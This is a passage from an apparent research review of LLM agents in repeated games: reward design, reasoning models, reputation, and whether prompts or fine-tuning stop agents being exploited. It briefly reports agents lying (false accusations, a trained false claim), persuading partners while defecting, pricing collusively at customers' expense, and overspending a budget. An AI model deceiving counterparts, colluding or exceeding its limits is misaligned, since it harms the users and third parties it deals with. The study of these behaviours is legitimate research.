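A model trained on the joint reward scores higher by cooperating with the defector, because the defector's 4 points count as much as its own. The norm-based reward favours neither move, because it penalises only defection against a cooperator. The selfish and combined rewards both favour defection.

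Under the combined reward, even a learner that looks only one round ahead does best by playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move. If the partner has just cooperated, defecting incurs a penalty of 3. Defecting then earns 1 if the partner cooperates again and −2 if the partner defects, while cooperating earns 3 or 0, so cooperating is better in both cases. If the partner has just defected, no penalty applies, and defecting is better because it earns 4 or 1 instead of 3 or 0.

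The trained models broadly behaved as these calculations predict. After training against tit-for-tat, the model with the joint reward cooperated almost regardless of its partner's last move, even in a different game where both players would have earned more by defecting. The model with the norm-based reward almost never defected against a cooperator. It also came to cooperate in general during training, which its reward didn't require, but in later tests against a random partner it mostly defected after its partner did. The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time during training and rarely defected against a cooperator. Two tit-for-tat players starting from a random past round would do the same, since they can get stuck in either cooperation or defection.

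These models may have learned more about the two action labels than about morality. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, the selfish model appeared cooperative and the others appeared selfish, because each kept choosing the label it had learned. The models still behaved as trained with new labels, action3 and action4, as long as these appeared in the usual order. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns in the payoff table again made the selfish model look more cooperative than the moral ones. The models also had only 2 billion parameters and a one-round memory, far less than a modern agent has.

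Lerer and Peysakhovich, Piche and colleagues, and Tennant and colleagues used different games, algorithms and models, but all found that rewarding an agent for the joint score produces cooperation that a defector can exploit. Helpfulness training would have the same effect if it taught a model to value its rival's points. However, it rewards the model for satisfying a user, so the rival's interests should matter only if the model mistakes the rival for the user or extends its helpfulness to everyone it deals with.

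### Reasoning models and reputation

Reasoning models have usually also had a lot of reinforcement learning, but on tasks without a rival, such as mathematics and programming. This training could still affect how they treat a rival, by making them better at working out what is in their interest. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models in games where cooperation was in a player's interest under some rules but not others. They did not train any of the models, and their prompts told each one that it was rational and self-interested and that the welfare of others had no value in itself.

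In their donation game, nine agents meet in changing pairs. One agent in each pair can give up 1 point so that the other gains 5. The same two agents never meet twice, so the recipient can't return the favour. In some versions, the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did, and all later partners can read it.

These messages can make giving worthwhile. A donor in one round becomes a recipient in the next, so an agent that gives up 1 point to keep its good reputation can receive 5 points a round later. If points in the next round are worth γ times as much as points now, giving is worthwhile when 5γ is at least 1, or γ is at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues set γ at 0.99. Self-interested agents should never give if there are no messages, because nobody learns who gave. They should also never give if the game has a known last round, because giving in that round can't be rewarded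 later, which removes the reason to give in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

The table shows how often the agents gave, as a percentage of rounds.

| Model | Known end, with messages | No known end, no messages | No known end, with messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Giving pays in theory* | *No* | *No* | *Yes* |
| GPT-4o Mini (chat) | 96 | 36 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (chat) | 54 | 0 | 94 |
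| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 0 | 8 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off (chat) | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi-K2 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 69 |

The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models almost never gave when giving didn't benefit them, and gave in most rounds when it did. They also gave less when γ was lower. Some chat models gave too much. GPT-4o Mini gave in 96 per cent of rounds in a game with a known end, despite instructions to care only about its own points. It also cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds in a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and no messages, where all the reasoning models always defected.

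This over-cooperation comes mostly from GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, so it isn't typical of chat models. Zhu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing DeepSeek-V3.1 with its reasoning turned on and off. In the donation game, the two modes behaved almost identically. In the prisoner's dilemma with messages and no known end, turning reasoning on raised cooperation from 68 to 100 per cent. Reasoning therefore made this model more cooperative when cooperating brought higher payoffs, without making it more exploitable when it didn't. That may help explain why Li and Shirado found less cooperation among reasoning models, if defecting brought higher payoffs in the games they used.

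Models that miss the value of cooperation can also be too selfish. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused to give anything in the unending game with messages, reasoning that it would never meet the same partner again and that nothing it did could affect how it was treated later. In the same game, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on chose to give, because a bad reputation would mean 5 fewer points each time it was a recipient.

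Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never posted messages. The others gave it less and less as it met more of them and their warnings accumulated. In a harder test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the other agents still finished with more points than the attackers, partly because they checked the accusations against their own experience.

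## Whether prompting repairs the weakness

A developer who builds on another company's model usually can't retrain it on payoffs, but can rewrite its prompt in minutes. A good prompt should stop the model from cooperating with partners who defect, but leave it cooperating with partners who cooperate. In the notation used for Affonso's games, q (cooperation after a defection) should be low and r (cooperation after cooperation) should be high. A simple order to defect in every round lowers q, but then the model never gets the gains from mutual cooperation.

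### Clearer instructions

GPT-4o can look like an unconditional cooperator or a conditional one, depending on how its instructions are worded. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave it a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. GPT-4o didn't know which role it would have, so it answered three questions: what it would do as first mover, as second mover if the first mover cooperated, and as second mover if the first mover defected. The last two answers correspond to r and q. The researchers ran 50 sessions with each of six sets of payoffs.

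The original prompt used instructions that economists had written for people in a laboratory. With it, GPT-4o cooperated after 86 to 100 per cent of the other player's defections, depending on the payoffs. With a rewritten prompt, it cooperated after 0 to 8 per cent of them. When the other player had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated an average of 95 per cent of the time with the original prompt and 98 per cent with the new one, so the new prompt meets both requirements.

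The original instructions are long, and much of the text makes no sense to a language model. They tell the reader to raise a hand to ask a question, refer to diagrams on the page, and describe two kinds of game in general terms before giving any payoffs. The new version removes most of this. It also adds a sentence telling the model to choose what it thinks will maximise its points, so the improvement could come from the clearer text or from the stated goal.

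Two more prompts help separate these explanations. Both kept the shorter text but dropped the added sentence. One told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible. The other told it not to be purely self-interested, and to consider whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other player acted the same way. The table shows GPT-4o's average cooperation as second mover under all four prompts. The last two columns show a first mover's expected points against it if a lone defector gets 90 points and a lone cooperator gets 10, while each player gets 65 for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection.

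| Instructions | Cooperation after cooperation (%) | Cooperation after defection (%) | First mover's points for cooperating | First mover's points for defecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, written for people | 95 | 95 | 62 | 87 |
| Rewritten | 98 | 2 | 64 | 26 |
| Rewritten, self-interested | 100 | 34 | 65 | 47 |
| Rewritten, moral | 99 | 0 | 64 | 25 |

Lu and colleagues describe GPT-4o's behaviour under the first two prompts as qualitatively similar, because it cooperated far more than people did under both. But the two prompts give a partner opposite incentives, since cheating gains 25 points under the original instructions and loses 38 under the rewritten ones.

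The stated goal is unlikely to explain the improvement. The moral prompt contained no instruction to maximise points, yet GPT-4o defected after nearly every defection by its opponent. The self-interested prompt stated the goal most forcefully but produced more forgiveness than either of the other short prompts.

These results also make kindness an unlikely explanation for the original 95 per cent. If GPT-4o had cooperated with defectors because it cared about them, it should have kept doing so when a prompt asked it to consider good outcomes. Confusion fits the results better. The answer format used 1 for the cooperative option in all three questions, so a model that had lost track of the rules and answered 1 each time would look like an unconditional cooperator. A quiz on the rules, like the one Fontana and colleagues gave their models, would help show whether GPT-4o understood the game.

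But the good results under the rewritten prompt may not reflect much understanding either. The question came with two sample answers, and the first began 1, 1, 0, which means cooperating first, returning cooperation and punishing defection. GPT-4o nearly always chose this strategy, and it may have copied the sample. The sample doesn't explain why results differed between the two sets of instructions, since it probably appeared with both. Another reason for doubt is that GPT-4o returned cooperation every time under the self-interested prompt, although a second mover who wants only points should defect whatever the first mover does. Returning cooperation gives up 25 points at the payoffs in the table. The researchers limited answers to 20 characters, so GPT-4o had no room to work out the payoffs in writing.

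In a one-round game, a second mover also can't gain from punishing or rewarding anyone, so GPT-4o's answers show how it responds to a defection but not whether it would keep doing so over many rounds. In the one-round histories that Pal and colleagues used, GPT-4o never cooperated after its partner had defected, which matches its behaviour under the rewritten prompt.

### Fine-tuning on a stated goal

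Lu and colleagues conclude that prompts are too fragile, because a wording that works in one game may fail in another, and they propose fine-tuning instead. They used a formula for what the agent should want to calculate its best choices for 400 sets of payoffs in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices and the reasoning behind them. For the calculation, they assumed that the other player cooperates as often as people did in the original experiment.

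They trained one model to want only its own expected payoff. For another, which they call moral, the goal was

U = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × expected payoff if both players used this strategy

with κ set to one half. The second term asks what would happen if everyone behaved like the agent, an idea from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Both terms count only the agent's own points, but each player is equally likely to move first or second, so the agent has to consider how its strategy works out in both roles.

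The moral model cooperated after 89 per cent of cooperative first moves and 6 per cent of defections, slightly worse on both counts than GPT-4o under the rewritten prompt. The self-interested model never cooperated as second mover, so partners could not profit by defecting against it but also had no reason to cooperate.

The self-interested model remained easy to exploit as first mover, because it always cooperated in that role. If two copies played each other, the first would cooperate and the second would defect every time. At the payoffs in the table, the first mover would get 10 points and the second 90. Given its own predictions about other players, the model should have defected as first mover. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice.

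Even a carefully chosen goal can favour giving in to a defector. In one set of payoffs, a lone defector gets 90 points and a lone cooperator gets 10, while each player gets 45 if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. The two players together therefore earn 100 points when only one cooperates and 90 when both do. Since the agent could end up in either role, the second term of the formula favours a strategy in which one player always gives way. In this game, the moral model cooperated after 32 per cent of cooperative moves and 38 per cent of defections. When the researchers left out cues about the agent's identity, it had the worst possible result on both measures, cooperating after every defection and never after cooperation.

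The training also carried over imperfectly to other games. In a trust game, the self-interested model returned part of its partner's money 55 per cent of the time, although keeping everything paid more. In an ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points, although rejecting left it with only 10. Fine-tuning on a formula changed GPT-4o's behaviour a great deal, but a developer would still have to test the result in each new game, as with a prompt.

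### Reasoning before answering

One simple change to a prompt is to ask the model to reason before it chooses. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* compares three prompts in 50-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of one model. The model named its move directly under the first prompt, reasoned step by step before choosing under the second, and reasoned in a private scratchpad under the third. The table gives the highest average cooperation rate consistent with each published distance from equilibrium.

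| Model | Direct answer (%) | Step-by-step reasoning (%) | Private scratchpad (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 22 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 15 | 67 |

Step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated cooperation in the Llama-3-70B pairs and removed most of it in the Qwen pairs. These models already retaliated against Llama-3-8B when they answered directly, so reasoning did not repair a weakness in them. It reduced Llama-3-70B's earnings with its own copy from 3 points per round to about 1.

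The prompt may have steered the models' reasoning. It told them to maximise their own totals and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so a model that reasoned aloud could simply have repeated that conclusion. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that removing the statement made no difference in their tests of the prompt's wording. Even without the statement, a model may apply the textbook analysis of a single round to a repeated game, where that analysis doesn't hold in the same way.

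The averages also hide large differences between games. With the scratchpad, Qwen2.5-32B's distance from equilibrium averaged 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.94 across ten games, so most games must have ended near one extreme or the other. A developer who tried this prompt once or twice could easily conclude that the prompt preserves cooperation or that it destroys cooperation.

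Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, also nearly always defected when Lu and colleagues gave them the rewritten prompt. They cooperated after about 1 per cent of cooperative first moves and after almost no defections. Defecting is the correct choice in a one-round game with instructions to maximise points, so this result doesn't show that reasoning makes models unable to cooperate. In Zhu and colleagues' reputation games, turning on DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning made it cooperate more when cooperating was to its advantage. Reasoning seems to help a model follow the incentives it recognises, so a prompt that describes the benefits of a lasting relationship should work better than one that only asks for more thought.

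### Instructions to play tit-for-tat

A developer could tell the model which strategy to use instead of relying on its judgement. Piche and colleagues tried this with an assistant model that had not been trained on their games. For the prisoner's dilemma, they prompted the model to play A in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move, and they stressed twice that following the strategy was crucial. The model behaved much like a tit-for-tat player, so a prompt was enough in this game.

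The researchers wrote similar prompts for Split No-Comm, in which players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and Trust-and-Split, in which players exchange messages and then divide coins. In the prompts, they defined cooperation and defection for each game and told the model to respond in kind. The model did not achieve robust cooperation in either game, unlike most of the models they trained with Advantage Alignment.

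The instructions themselves were sound. A player that followed them perfectly would cooperate with a copy of itself and earn about 128 points per round in Split No-Comm and 50 in Trust-and-Split, the most that two players can average. Against a constant defector, it would earn less than a player that was greedy from the start, but only in the first round. Over ten rounds, it would average about 81 points in Split No-Comm and 27 in Trust-and-Split, compared with 82.5 and 27.5 for the greedy player.

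The strategy is much harder to carry out in Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model only has to copy a letter. In Split No-Comm, the model has to compare both players' values for each type of item, calculate what a cooperative partner would have claimed last round, and then work out its own claim from a new set of values. In Trust-and-Split, it also has to check the partner's message against the hand the game reveals at the end of the round. If both players use the strategy, a single mistake can set off a chain of retaliation.

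The definitions also don't cover every move. In Trust-and-Split, cooperating with the losing hand means claiming no coins, and defecting means lying and claiming all ten. A partner who tells the truth but claims four coins does neither. The model has to decide whether to punish this, and a partner who discovers that the model tolerates small claims can keep making them.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the failure. After Advantage Alignment, Qwen-2.5-7B usually reciprocated in both games, so a model with 7 billion parameters can represent a reciprocal strategy. A larger model might follow the prompt correctly without further training. Piche and colleagues also found that their models' behaviour could change with the format required for stating actions, so a prompt that works with one format needs retesting with another.

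A short program could compare the partner's last claim with the cooperative one and tell the model whether to cooperate or punish in the next round. The model would still write the messages. In Split No-Comm, where both players' values are public, the program could choose the whole move. A program wouldn't help in a negotiation where nobody can define cheating in advance.

### Information about the partner

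Adding one sentence about the partner to the prompt can get a model to resume cooperating. In games run by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 forgave an early defection only when they told it in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This helped in a different game, the battle of the sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. GPT-4 had failed to take turns with a partner who alternated between the two options, but began to do so when asked to predict first. Prediction might also help against a defector, since a model that predicts another defection has less reason to cooperate, but the experiment didn't test this because the partner was alternating to coordinate.

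Information that makes a model more forgiving can also make it easier to exploit. If a prompt mentions mistakes without giving their rate, the model could treat every defection as a mistake, even when its partner defects in every round. Including the rate would be safer. If a partner defects by accident in one round out of ten, the probability of four accidental defections in a row is 1 in 10,000, so the model should soon conclude that the defections are deliberate.

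### Assigned attitudes

Prompts often give an agent a personality instead of a rule. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, then had copies of the same model play each other in four games. Neither agent was told the other's personality. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent received a penalty of 1 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it received no penalty and its partner received a penalty of 5.

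In single rounds, Mistral Large agents labelled cooperative or selfish behaved almost exactly as labelled. Cooperative pairs nearly always cooperated, selfish pairs never did, and mixed pairs cooperated half the time, as they would if each agent followed its own label. GPT-4o behaved similarly when the agents couldn't communicate. Neither label is a good repair, because the selfish one removes cooperation with everyone and the cooperative one includes no instruction to stop when the partner defects.

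DeepSeek-V3 often cooperated even when told to be selfish. Pairs with this prompt cooperated in 74 per cent of decisions on average when they sent no messages or exchanged only numbers, and in 33 per cent when they could write to each other in English. An agent with this prompt would therefore often have been easy to exploit. The gap was larger in ten-round games, where by the last round selfish pairs cooperated 96 per cent of the time with numerical messages and 18 per cent with messages in English.

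In ten-round games, GPT-4o agents given a cooperative personality seem to have cooperated conditionally, although they were not told to. When mixed pairs exchanged numbers, the two agents together cooperated in 19 per cent of last-round decisions. The cooperative agent therefore cooperated in at most 38 per cent of its last-round decisions, while pairs of cooperative agents still cooperated fully. However, every agent knew which round was the last, and the prompt said that only that round's penalty would count, so the cooperative agent also had an unusually strong reason to defect then.

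A model can also write a complete strategy from an instructed attitude before the game begins. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions, then simulated how populations using those strategies would evolve. How well aggressive strategies did compared with cooperative ones depended on which model wrote them, so an instruction's effect varies by model. But a developer can test a written strategy against a constant defector and a constant cooperator before using it, and discard it if it fails against either. Because the strategy is fixed, a partner also can't talk the agent out of it during the game.

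### Persuasive messages and long games

Talk had a large effect on GPT-4o in the experiment by Buscemi and colleagues. In mixed pairs, with one cooperative and one selfish agent, cooperation in the last round was 53 per cent when the agents exchanged messages in English and 19 per cent when they exchanged numbers. The prompt told the agents to be convincing. The cooperative agents may have persuaded their selfish partners to cooperate, or the selfish agents may have persuaded their partners to keep cooperating while they themselves defected. The selfish agents must have cooperated at least occasionally, because otherwise the average for the two agents could not have exceeded 50 per cent. But without separate rates for each agent, we can't tell whether talk made the cooperative agents easier to exploit.

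Not all the talk was manipulative. In one example, a selfish GPT-4o agent openly argued that both players should defect, and then defected.

In price negotiations, instructions about goals and tone have done little to improve results. Qwen3-30B sometimes exceeded its budget despite instructions to spend as little as possible, and instructions to bargain aggressively didn't significantly change prices in Anthropic's market. These prompts gave the agent an aim or a style but no way to check the other side's claims or compare an offer with its limit. Software could enforce the limit by blocking any offer beyond it.

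In a long game, a prompt's effect can last if the model sees the instructions again in every round. Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents set prices for 300 rounds. Before each decision, an agent read its instructions, recent sales data and its notes from earlier rounds. One prompt told it to maximise long-run profit and avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore riskier options and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds. Full competition would produce a price of about 1.47, and a monopoly about 1.93.

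| Model | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned to be self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned to be moral | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.20 |

High prices are a form of cooperation between the sellers, at their customers' expense. A few words in the prompt still affected GPT-4o's prices after 280 rounds, and fine-tuning reduced this effect by at most about a third. Because each model mainly played a copy of itself, the experiment can't show how well either prompt would protect a seller from a rival trained to exploit it.

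The amount of history in the prompt can matter as much as the instructions. In Fontana and colleagues' games, Llama 2 drifted back to cooperating with a constant defector only when it could see the whole record. Cutting the record to ten rounds prevented this, and the model still cooperated readily with partners who mostly cooperated. The change made no difference to the other two models tested. A shorter record also helps a partner who defects so rarely that each defection no longer appears in the prompt after a while.

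An opponent trained against a prompted model could also find cases the prompt doesn't cover, much as training led Qwen-2.5-7B to a false claim that GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A demanding test would be to add a warning about false claims to GPT-OSS-120B's instructions, train a new opponent against the warned model, and check whether that model still cooperates with an honest partner.
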